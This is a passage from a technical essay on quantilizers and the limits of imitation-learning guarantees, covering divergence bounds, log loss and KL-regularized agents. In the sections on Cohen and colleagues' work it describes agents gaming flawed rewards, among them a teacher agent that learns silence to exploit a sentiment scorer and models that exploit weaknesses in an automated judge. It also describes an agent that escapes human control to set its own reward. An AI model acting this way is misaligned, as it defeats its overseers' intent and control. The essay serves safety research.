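Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail with human demonstrators. A trader may react to a phone call that the model's inputs leave out, or the model may be too small to represent what traders do. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct cases where some policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of only ε² from the expert, but training with log loss produces one whose squared distance is of the order of ε²T. If the best available policy has an error of 0.00001, the trained policy's error over 1,000 steps could be around 0.01. Another estimator avoids this growth but requires too much computation to use in practice. In the worst case, error grows in proportion to T for every method that adds up a separate loss for each step.

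If a candidate policy gives probability zero to an action that occurs even once in the demonstrations, its log loss is infinite and training rejects it, however good it is elsewhere. When no candidate is exactly right, log loss therefore favours policies that spread their probability widely. This is a problem for a quantilizer, because giving a rare action too much probability can break the cost bound, while giving it too little does not.

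Human demonstrations also contain slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who follows a good policy most of the time but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution. The learner has to match the good policy, and the number of recorded trajectories it needs grows exponentially with their length T, roughly as (1 − η)^(−T). With slips in 1% of steps and 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 23,000. If the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice in the situations it reaches, the number grows only polynomially in T. Designers can avoid the problem by counting slips as part of H, but then the harm from slips counts towards the human expected cost.

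Continuous actions cause a different difficulty, because a tiny error can leave two distributions with no overlap. If an expert always applies a force of exactly 2 newtons and the imitator always applies 2.001, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that this makes learning in total variation or Hellinger distance infeasible for deterministic experts. They also prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The lack of overlap is a less severe problem for H, because human demonstrators vary their movements and their distributions can therefore overlap with a model's.

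A common workaround is to sort the actions into bins. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that if the system is stable and the policy smooth enough, log loss keeps its good rates with binned actions, apart from an extra error from the binning. But when the agent picks a bin, it carries out that bin's representative action, and humans may have taken that exact action with probability zero. A guarantee about bins therefore carries over to real harm only if all the actions in a bin are about equally harmful.

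### What an average error allows on a rare set

Suppose the theory holds and the imitator has an error of 0.01. For any set S of actions, let h = H(S) and m = M(S). Recording only whether an action is in S cannot increase the total variation distance, the Hellinger distance or either KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). The limit of 0.01 therefore also applies to the resulting two-outcome distributions, and we can solve for the largest m it allows. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) proves that for divergences of this kind, no better bound on m follows from h and the divergence alone.

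The worst-case imitator reproduces the relative frequencies of all the ordinary trades, but it makes each of them about 1% less often than people do and shifts that probability to the crash.

**Total variation.** By definition, a total variation distance of d gives m ≤ h + d. For a cost function that never exceeds c_max, moving probability d from harmless actions to the most harmful one adds at most d × c_max to the expected cost. After selection,

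$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_H[c] + d\,c_{\max}}{q}.$$

Once d reaches q, the right-hand side is at least c_max, so the bound is trivial. In the running example, m can be 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, which is more than q. The crash then fills the whole selected fraction and has probability 100%.

**Forward KL.** A forward KL of e requires

$$h\ln\frac{h}{m} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-m} \le e.$$

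If humans never take any action in S, then h is zero and the condition reduces to −ln(1 − m) ≤ e, or m ≤ 1 − exp(−e), which is almost exactly e when e is small. The imitator can therefore put a probability of about 0.01 on actions that no human would take.

For the crash, h is 0.000001 and the solution is m ≈ 0.00996. The first term is then about −0.0000092 and the second about 0.0100089, which add up to 0.01. Dividing m by q gives 0.996, so the quantilizer crashes the market in 99.6% of its decisions.

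These figures are for an error of 0.01 nats over the whole decision. Language model developers usually report loss per token, and forward KL adds up along a sequence. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, at which point m could exceed 0.9999 even before any selection.

Forward KL can also be infinite when the cost bound still holds. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that estimates a rare event's probability as its frequency in the data. If no market crash occurs in 100,000 human decisions, which has a 90% chance of happening, the model gives crashes a probability of zero. Its forward KL is then infinite, but a quantilizer that selects from it never crashes the market.

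**Reverse KL.** Here the roles change, and a reverse KL of r requires

$$m\ln\frac{m}{h} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-h} \le r.$$

A finite reverse KL rules out actions that humans never take, but for actions that are merely rare, the protection is much weaker. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a simple consequence,

$$m \le \frac{r + \ln 2}{\ln(1/h)}.$$

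The bound depends on the human probability only through its logarithm. For the crash, the bound is 0.703/13.8, or about 0.051, which is above q and so doesn't help. The exact condition gives a tighter bound of m ≈ 0.00157. The first term is then 0.00157 × ln(1,570), or about 0.01155, and the second is about −0.00157, so they sum to 0.01 after rounding. With this m, the quantilizer crashes the market in about 16% of its decisions.

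This is better than certainty, but still 1,570 times the risk the designers accepted. If the crash were a million times rarer among humans, at one in a trillion, the same reverse KL would allow m ≈ 0.00052, and the quantilizer would still choose the crash about 5% of the time. Log loss also doesn't bound reverse KL, so a developer would need another training method to get even this guarantee.

**Squared Hellinger distance.** The two-outcome version implies that √m exceeds √h by at most D. Squaring gives

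$$m \le \left(\sqrt{h} + D\right)^2 \le 2h + 2D^2.$$

The first term, 2h, is a constant multiple of the human probability and would cause no trouble. The second is additive slack, a fixed amount by which M's probability for a set may exceed H's, however rarely humans act from that set. When D² = 0.01, the slack is 0.02. The exact two-outcome condition allows m ≈ 0.0102, slightly above q, so the crash can again be certain.

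For rare harms, this form is still much better than converting Hellinger distance to total variation. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 allows an action with a human probability of 50% to rise to about 60%, so the total variation distance can be about 0.1, but it allows the probability of the crash to rise only to about 0.01. Foster and colleagues show that with a stochastic expert, the shortfall in expected reward generally shrinks only as 1/√n, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The additive slack on a rare set shrinks faster, as 1/n.

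The table collects the results and adds the error that would keep the crash to at most twice its human probability.

| Measure | Largest M(crash) at an error of 0.01 | Largest probability after selection | Error that keeps M(crash) within 2 × H(crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010001 | 100% | 0.000001 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0102 | 100% | 0.00000017 |
| Forward KL | 0.00996 | 99.6% | 0.00000031 |
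| Reverse KL | 0.00157 | about 16% | 0.00000039 |

By each of these measures, the average error would have to be no larger than the probability that the human causes the harm. At that level, reverse KL has almost no advantage over forward KL.

### Why log loss tolerates the extra probability

Log loss scores the model only on actions that people took in the demonstrations. It penalises probability on any other action only indirectly, because probabilities sum to 1 and the demonstrated actions therefore get less.

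The worst-case imitator gives each ordinary trade about 0.99 times its human probability, which adds −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, to the loss per decision. The penalty would be practically the same whether humans crashed the market once in a thousand years or never. It would also be the same if the extra probability went to a harmless but eccentric trade.

Underrating an action increases the loss more than overrating it does. Suppose people make some trade 1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The ratio is again 10,000, but one demonstration in a hundred adds ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, to the loss. The average penalty is about 0.082 nats, eight times the penalty for overrating the crash by the same factor.

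Chen and colleagues build a positive theory on this asymmetry. They measure the fraction of demonstrated behaviour that a model underrates by a factor of N or more. This fraction measures the tail of the human-to-imitator log ratio, and they describe forward KL as the mean of that log ratio. A forward KL of 0.01 means that the model underrates at most about 0.17% of human behaviour by a factor of 1,000. They prove that log loss can make the fraction small even when forward KL is large, because every demonstration that the model underrates by a factor of N or more adds at least ln N to its loss. The argument limits the human-to-imitator ratio, which matters for usefulness, but gives no similar limit on the imitator-to-human ratio, which the cost bound depends on.

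With enough data, even a small penalty affects which policy training selects. Over 10,000 demonstrations, 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 100 nats, which is easily enough for training to select a policy without the error if the class contains one. But a surplus of 0.00001 nats per decision adds up to only 0.1 nats over the same data, which chance variation in the demonstrations can easily outweigh. After selection, this surplus corresponds to a crash probability of about 0.1%.

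Developers cannot work out the surplus from the validation loss either, because that loss also includes the humans' own unpredictability, which nobody knows exactly. A validation loss of 3.01 nats could come from a perfect model of slightly erratic traders or from a flawed model of steadier ones. *Physical AI* warns that low validation loss does not guarantee success at a task, and recommends complete trial runs as well. Trial runs would soon expose an imitator that crashes the market in 1% of its decisions. But if the probability of a crash is 0.00001 per decision, 10,000 trial decisions have a 90% chance of showing no crash.

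The worst case assumes that all of the error falls on one action. Suppose instead that the model spreads a surplus probability of 0.01 evenly over 10,000 strange trades that people rarely make. Each then gets an extra 0.000001, and the crash is only twice as likely as it should be. But if 500 of these trades are harmful and score higher than anything people normally do, their total probability is at least 0.0005, and the quantilizer's selection raises it to 5%. A flawed utility function is likely to produce such a group, because people have had little occasion to correct its scores for trades they rarely make.

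### When costs have a ceiling

The best argument for behaviour cloning is that an average guarantee is enough if the harm from any action has a known limit and the error is far below q. The strongest support comes from Rohatgi and colleagues, who show that the largest possible gap in expected reward between expert and imitator, among all reward functions whose total lies between 0 and 1, is exactly the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions. Total variation is therefore the right measure when stakes are bounded and there is no selection, and selection multiplies its contribution by at most 1/q.

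Suppose the designers will accept an expected cost of at most B per decision, where B is below c_max. The total variation bound meets this target when

$$d \le \frac{q\,B - \mathbb{E}_H[c]}{c_{\max}}.$$

Designers who know only d, the human expected cost and the ceiling cannot relax this condition, because in cases like the crash an imitator can reach the limit exactly. For the running example, with a cost of 1 for a crash, the numbers are:

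| Total variation distance | Largest crash probability after selection | Multiple of the 0.0001 the designers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1001 | 1,001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 101 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 2 |

An error of 0.0001 still allows a crash in about one decision in a hundred, even though it is only a hundredth of q. The error must be small compared with q × B/c_max, so a more serious harm requires a more accurate imitator. A designer who would accept one crash in a thousand decisions would need a total variation distance of at most 0.000009.

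The condition is even stricter if designers want to keep the original form of the guarantee, in which the bound is C/q times the human expected cost. They then need d × c_max to be at most (C − 1) times the human expected cost. For the crash with C = 2, the error can be at most one in a million, whatever the value of q.

The reply succeeds where harm is common and mild. For example, human traders at a desk might lose an average of $50 per order in ways the utility function ignores, while an exchange rule limits the loss on any order to $10,000. With q = 0.1 and perfect imitation, the bound is $500 per order. A total variation distance of 0.001 adds $10 to the human average and raises the bound to $600, an increase that few designers would insist on a ratio cap to avoid.

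Hellinger distance makes the reply stronger for rare harms. The calculation for sets extends to any cost between 0 and c_max and gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_H[c] + 2\,c_{\max}D^2}{q}.$$

To keep the crash below one in a thousand decisions, D² must be at most 0.000004. With the class of a trillion policies and δ = 0.01, Foster and colleagues' rate achieves this with about 16 million demonstrations. Reaching the same target through total variation would take about 800 billion. Sixteen million recorded decisions is realistic for a stock exchange, so in a favourable case behaviour cloning can meet an absolute limit on risk. This guarantee would still depend on realizability, which more data cannot ensure.

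Without a ceiling on costs, none of these guarantees limits the expected harm. Suppose people make a trade once in a trillion decisions and it loses $1 billion, so their expected loss is a tenth of a cent per decision. With q = 0.01 and a perfect imitator, the quantilizer's expected loss would be at most 10 cents. With a reverse KL of 0.01, the quantilizer could make the trade about 5% of the time, for an expected loss of about $52 million. If the trade were rarer and its loss proportionally larger, people's expected loss would stay the same but the quantilizer's could be even larger, because the probability allowed by the KL bound falls only logarithmically as the trade becomes rarer.

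In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find the same mechanism in language-model training that penalizes KL divergence from a base model. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, which makes the danger less immediate, but they expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. A quantilizer's designers face a harder problem because they do not know the cost function. For example, an exchange rule can cap the money lost on one order, but it does not limit the harm to everyone else when the market crashes.

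## A Bayesian imitator of a trusted policy

An imitator with a small average error may put surplus probability on the crash, but a more careful learner might put the surplus somewhere harmless or have none. Cohen and colleagues prove that in a situation unlike anything in its data, a Bayesian imitator, which is one kind of ideal learner, must give some probability to simple behaviours that the humans would never choose. An agent that optimizes over the imitator's predictions can seek those behaviours out.

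A Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how humans pick their actions and gives each one a prior weight. After every demonstration, it multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to the human's action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

The paper studies KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which is closely related to quantilization. The agent maximizes reward while staying near a base policy in KL divergence. The paper's results about the imitator also apply to a quantilizer, because they don't depend on which agent uses the imitator. Its main conclusion about the agent is that it can become nearly a pure maximizer with only a modest KL divergence from the base policy. This applies to a quantilizer only if q is very small or the quantilizer selects separately at many steps.

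### Two ways of staying near the imitator

Write π for the regularized agent's distribution over actions and R for its reward. If the designers charge the agent β for every nat of KL(π||M), its best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{M(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a standard result, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. A quantilizer multiplies M(a) by 1/q above the cut-off and by zero below it, whereas the regularized agent multiplies it by a factor that rises smoothly with reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the factor is at most e^(1/β). A β of about 0.217 therefore gives the same cap of 100 as q = 0.01.

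Developers often use far weaker penalties. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a β of 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With a single reward between 0 and 1, that would put the cap at e^1000, which is too large to give any protection.

Neither agent corrects the imitator's errors among actions with equal scores. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the regularized optimum keeps the base policy's odds between equally rewarded answers. If 5% of the imitator's full-score answers involve cheating, then 5% of the regularized agent's full-score answers will too. The same holds for a quantilizer's answers above its cut-off.

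Designers can also set a hard limit on KL(π||M) instead of penalizing it, which makes the two designs differ more. Since Q(a) is at most M(a)/q, a quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. An agent with a KL limit of 4.6 nats has more freedom, because it can use the whole allowance to make one action more likely. Even with H as the base, it could crash the market in about 38% of its decisions, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer. A quantilizer may therefore be unable to follow a bad policy that satisfies the same KL limit.

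### Small divergences that do not add up

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the humans, while the agent is far from the humans. Proposition 1 of the paper shows this with a single yes-or-no action.

Let ε be any positive number up to 1. Suppose humans never take a certain action, the imitator takes it with probability ε/2, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the humans' divergence from the imitator is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. The agent does no optimizing, so the failure comes entirely from the imitator.

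Ratio caps don't have this problem, because the agent's cap relative to H is at most its cap relative to M times M's cap C relative to H. In this example, the agent's cap relative to M is 1, but no finite C exists, because M gives positive probability to an action that has none under H. A designer who required a ratio cap would therefore reject this imitator, even though its forward KL is small.

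A cap on the imitator also repairs the chain for KL-regularized agents. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|H) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|M) + \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{M(a)}{H(a)} \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|M) + \ln C.$$

With a cap of C = 2, the imitator's errors add at most 0.69 nats. Without a cap, they can add a very large amount, because the log ratio is averaged over the agent's actions, and an optimizing agent may mostly take actions to which the imitator assigns too much probability. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that never assigns an action more probability than the human does, which corresponds to C = 1.

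Cohen and colleagues still consider KL divergence a better constraint than total variation distance, because a finite KL divergence rules out actions that are impossible under the base policy. Their Theorem 2 shows that under a total variation limit, the agent raises the probability only of optimal actions, even when the base policy imitates the humans perfectly. Moving a given amount of probability adds the same amount to the total variation distance wherever it goes, so the agent moves it from poor actions to the best ones.

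In the running example, an agent limited to a total variation distance of 0.01 from H can raise the probability of a crash from 0.000001 to 0.010001. A 0.01-quantilizer that selects from H can be at a total variation distance of 0.99 from H, yet it crashes the market with a probability of 0.0001. Ranking the two agents by total variation would therefore wrongly treat the quantilizer as riskier.

### Why the imitator keeps simple options open

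Proposition 1 only shows that the chain can break. Theorem 1 gives a reason to expect it to break for a Bayesian imitator.

Suppose no price in the demonstrations ever went below zero, and today one does. Call this event E. For any hypothesis ν about how traders behave, we can construct another, ν′, that makes the same predictions until E happens. After E, ν′ predicts that traders will follow a plan that nearly maximizes the agent's utility function, whatever the consequences. All the demonstrations come from before E, so the two hypotheses assign them identical probabilities. However absurd ν′ sounds, more demonstrations from that period would leave its weight relative to ν exactly where the prior put it.

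If prices had gone negative a hundred times in the data and traders had carried on as usual, the twin would have lost nearly all its weight immediately. The argument therefore works only if E is unprecedented.

How much weight the twin has depends on the prior. Like Taylor's burrito learner, the imitator in the paper uses a form of Solomonoff induction, in which a program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^(−n). The program for ν′ contains the program for ν plus some additions: a test for E, a definition of the utility function, a search for a high-scoring plan and a target that tells the search when to stop. If the additions take Δ bits, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν. Every hypothesis has a twin, so the twins together hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and after E they all predict the same behaviour. If π\* is that behaviour, then for every sequence of actions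 a that has positive probability under π\*,

$$M(a) > 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a).$$

The ratio of π\* to M is therefore always below 2^Δ, and an agent that switches to π\* has a KL divergence from the imitator of less than Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which gives a looser bound that is still valid.)

The length Δ is the sum of four terms:

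$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. K(U) is small for an agent that adds up its rewards, and K(E) is small if the new event is easy to describe. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

The remaining term is harder to interpret. In it, v is the expected utility that the plan must exceed, and ξ is the probability that the imitator's model gives to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues point out that adjusting v can make the product vξ a simple number. Rounding the product down to a power of two, for instance, secures at least half of the optimal value. If the history has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), naming the exponent takes about 20 bits plus some overhead. Each extra bit of precision roughly halves the shortfall from the optimal value.

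Cohen and colleagues stress that their bound on the penalty for inhuman behaviour doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, except that the simplest unprecedented event becomes harder to describe as demonstrations accumulate. One might expect the penalty to rise anyway, because the imitator comes to know the humans better. Strictly, the exponent in the stopping target also grows with the history, but describing it takes only about the logarithm of its size.

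None of this shows that the near-optimal plan is harmful. To reach that conclusion, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the utility function is flawed, that near-maximal scores require dangerous strategies, and that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy. Their main example is an agent that gets maximal reward by escaping human control and setting the reward itself.

### What the theorem means for a quantilizer

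The inequality for M is a ratio cap on π\*, with 2^Δ in place of 1/q, so Carey's comparison with rival strategies applies. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans with q = 2^(−Δ) achieves at least as much expected utility as π\* under the agent's own world model. If near-optimal plans are dangerous, that quantilizer is too, even if no human would ever carry out such a plan.

At q = 0.01, however, the theorem may give only a weak guarantee. The table shows the minimum probability that the near-optimal behaviour can have, assuming its plans rank highest.

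| Extra program length Δ | Least probability under M | Least probability after selection at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 100% |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 9.8% |
| 15 bits | 0.000031 | 0.31% |
| 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0.0095% |

At 20 bits, an action that humans never take becomes about as likely as the crash would be with a perfect imitator. But 20 bits is very short for a program that searches over plans, since fifty characters of ordinary source code take up 400 bits before compression. At 100 bits, the probability after selection could be as low as 10^(−28), which is too small to matter in practice. The theorem shows that a strict ratio cap always fails when humans never take the action, but the additive slack it guarantees can be negligible.

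Selecting separately at each step is more dangerous. As the agent carries out the first steps of the plan, they become part of the history. The twins predicted those steps and the other hypotheses did not, so the twins gain weight and the imitator assigns a higher probability to the rest of the plan. The plan's improbability is therefore mostly in its first steps. With q = 0.01 at every step, the quantilizer can overcome 6.6 bits of improbability per step, so it can overcome 100 bits in 16 steps if the improbability is spread over them.

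Suppose a plan needs 20 bits, divided evenly among its first four actions. Each of those actions then has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, given the ones before it. If each also ranks highest at its step, it fills the top 1%, and a quantilizer that picks one action at a time takes it with certainty. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans would choose this plan only about 0.01% of the time.

### Something new and simple always lies ahead

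The argument requires an unprecedented event that is easy to describe. Proposition 2 shows that there is always such an event still to come. The complexity of the simplest event that has not happened by time t but will happen later grows more slowly with t than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log log t.

The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived." Each is new when it first happens, and describing it takes little more than describing T. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, but some, such as 10^100, have very short ones, and there is always a larger number like this.

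An agent can exploit this by waiting. The KL divergence of a long run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so an agent that imitates the base policy until E occurs accumulates no divergence before then and can still use the full KL limit afterwards. Cohen and colleagues therefore say developers should consider the KL divergence over an agent's whole lifetime.

The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent has to wait. After a million steps, the next number that is simple enough might be ten million, and an agent that runs for only another thousand steps would never reach it. For ordinary deployments, the paper's practical comparison is more persuasive than the proposition. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time. Financial markets also produce novelties, such as new types of contract.

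### A language model that learns to say nothing

Solomonoff induction cannot run on any computer, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in an imitator that can. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, the agent's reward is a score from 0 to 1 that the model DistilBERT gives for how positive the reply sounds. An episode ends at 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the base policy, so the constraint is meant to keep the agent talking like a teacher in Mixtral's training text.

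The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built a policy network that cannot exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

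The agents learned to send empty messages. If the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Keeping exchanges short also leaves room for more of them. An agent with 20 nats used much of its budget in the first few messages. By then silence was the established pattern, and continuing it used little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to make that switch or guarantee an empty reply, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

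When Cohen and colleagues extended the episodes to 512 tokens without raising the budgets, the average divergence per token halved. Empty messages remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays low, as one would expect if most of the divergence occurs early in the episode.

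GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the agent with the larger budget, with 95% confidence intervals. The unmodified base model counts as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
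| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

More optimization made the teacher both worse and simpler. This alone doesn't show that the imitator was at fault, because a flawed reward could have the same effect even if the imitator modeled human teachers perfectly. To show that, Cohen and colleagues also need to argue that the agent strayed further from the training data than from Mixtral.

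They note that e^10 is about 22,026, so if the teacher kept saying nothing in at least one of every 22,000 conversations in the data, an agent could reproduce just those conversations at a divergence of at most 10 nats from the data. They find it implausible that teachers respond this way even that often to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So they infer that the agent's divergence from the data is above 10 nats, although its divergence from the model is at most 10.

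This is a judgement about the training data rather than a count, and it is less secure than the threshold of one in 22,000 suggests. That threshold applies to an agent that always shows the pattern. If silence dominates only 80% of the agent's transcripts, the silence alone pushes the divergence above 10 nats only if it dominates fewer than about one in 500,000 of the human teachers' conversations. That may well be the case, but it is harder to be sure.

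A quantilizer that chose among whole transcripts would probably have behaved better in this experiment. An agent can always show the pattern on a budget of 10 nats only if the pattern has a probability of at least one in 22,000 under the model. If the probability is near that minimum, a 0.01-quantilizer raises it to about 0.5%. Quantilizing token by token gives much less protection. Even q = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth of the options at each token, allows a total of 10.5 nats over 100 tokens.

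### How far the evidence reaches

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns an unrealistic algorithm. They argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. It is uncertain how closely neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites recent work that attributes the success of deep networks to how well they approximate it, but treats this only as a possibility. A network could generally prefer simple patterns without keeping a weight of 2^(−Δ) on every twin.

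The experiment also leaves out one part of the argument. In the theory, near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is probably optimal for this reward, but it is simple for unrelated reasons, and a model trained on text could readily predict it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitator to a simple behaviour, but not the claim that a model gives appreciable probability to a complicated plan merely because that plan maximizes something.

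A stronger base model and a more capable agent would push the result in opposite directions. Mixtral-8x7B was nearly state of the art when the paper appeared in October 2024, but it is now far behind the best models, and a stronger model might rate persistent silence as much less likely. The agent was also small, with a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. A more capable one might find patterns that are more harmful or that the base model rates as more likely.

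In July 2025, Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version whose abstract still says that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized to a purely predictive base policy. That is no longer accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve performance. A model trained without the penalty has even less to keep it near human behaviour.

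Experiments on newer models support the claim that KL penalties are weak in practice. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning until its score on unseen competition problems was about to fall, then continued with KL penalties of different strengths. Penalties with β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, while β = 1 kept the score stable but stopped it from improving. They explain that reverse KL only slightly penalizes a model for concentrating on a few "shortcut" patterns, provided the reference model already produces them. However, their reward was correct and their reference was an earlier version of the same model, so the result is not direct evidence about the gap between an imitator and humans.

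*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is closer to the problem of a flawed utility function. The paper reports training Llama-3.1-8B for high scores from an automated judge with exploitable weaknesses, using KL weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained models exploited the weaknesses to a similar degree at every weight. The experiment again tests the agent's distance from its base policy, not the base policy's distance from people.

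In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that staying near human behaviour works only until the designers want something humans couldn't do. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first answered that reward generalizes further, because people can reasonably reward a system for curing malaria even if they wouldn't have taken any of the intermediate steps themselves. The objection also applies to quantilizers, because their best plans come from the top fraction of what the imitator proposes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and aim for performance that is only "decently-superhuman".

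Ebtekar and Cohen use the argument about twins to make an agent defer to a safe mentor. Their agent has only ever received rewards between 0 and 1, but it considers a reward of −L possible, for some large L. When a simple, unprecedented event E happens, the agent's past experience cannot rule out the hypothesis that all rewards from then on will be −L. This lowers the agent's expected reward, so the mentor takes over. They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C here is a constant unrelated to the ratio cap, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. The agent is still uncomputable, and it is as wary of good new events as of bad ones.

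The theorem is also compatible with the view that imitation without selection is probably safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. An imitator that gives a disastrous plan a probability of 2^(−30) will carry it out about once in a billion attempts, but a quantilizer built on this imitator with q = 2^(−30) that ranks the plan highest will carry it out every time.

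## Chi-squared, Rényi and capped-ratio-with-exceptions guarantees

An imitator can have a small average error and still crash the market ten thousand times too often. A full ratio cap is so strict that an imitator fails it by taking a single inhuman action with probability 2^(−200). Several measures are stricter than a bound on average error but looser than a full cap. Some give large ratios more weight in the average, while another caps the ratio but allows exceptions with a small total probability.

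### Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm

Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the imitator-to-human ratio, so an action that the imitator makes 10,000 times too likely counts as only 9.2. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2(M\|H) = \sum_a M(a)\,\frac{M(a)}{H(a)} - 1 = \sum_a \frac{(M(a)-H(a))^2}{H(a)}.$$

When the humans are reckless 1% of the time and the imitator is reckless 10% of the time, chi-squared is about 0.82, compared with 0.144 for reverse KL. If the humans are instead reckless 10% of the time and the imitator 1%, chi-squared falls to 0.09.

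*Rényi divergence* of order α, where α is any number above 1, averages a power of the ratio and then returns to a logarithmic scale:

$$D_\alpha(M\|H) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a M(a)\left(\frac{M(a)}{H(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²). As the order α falls towards 1, it becomes reverse KL, and as α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that it changes continuously with α wherever it is finite. For the reckless imitator, it is 0.14 at order 1, 0.60 at order 2 and 2.05 at order 10, and it approaches ln 10, or 2.30, as α grows.

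Finite orders are useful when no ratio cap exists. Suppose the forces that people apply to a robot's joint follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the imitator's distribution is the same but centred 0.01 too high. The ratio grows without limit as the force increases, so no C is large enough. But the ratio is still only about 1.1 at ten standard deviations above the mean, a force that people practically never apply. A formula in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives a divergence of order 10 of only 0.0005.

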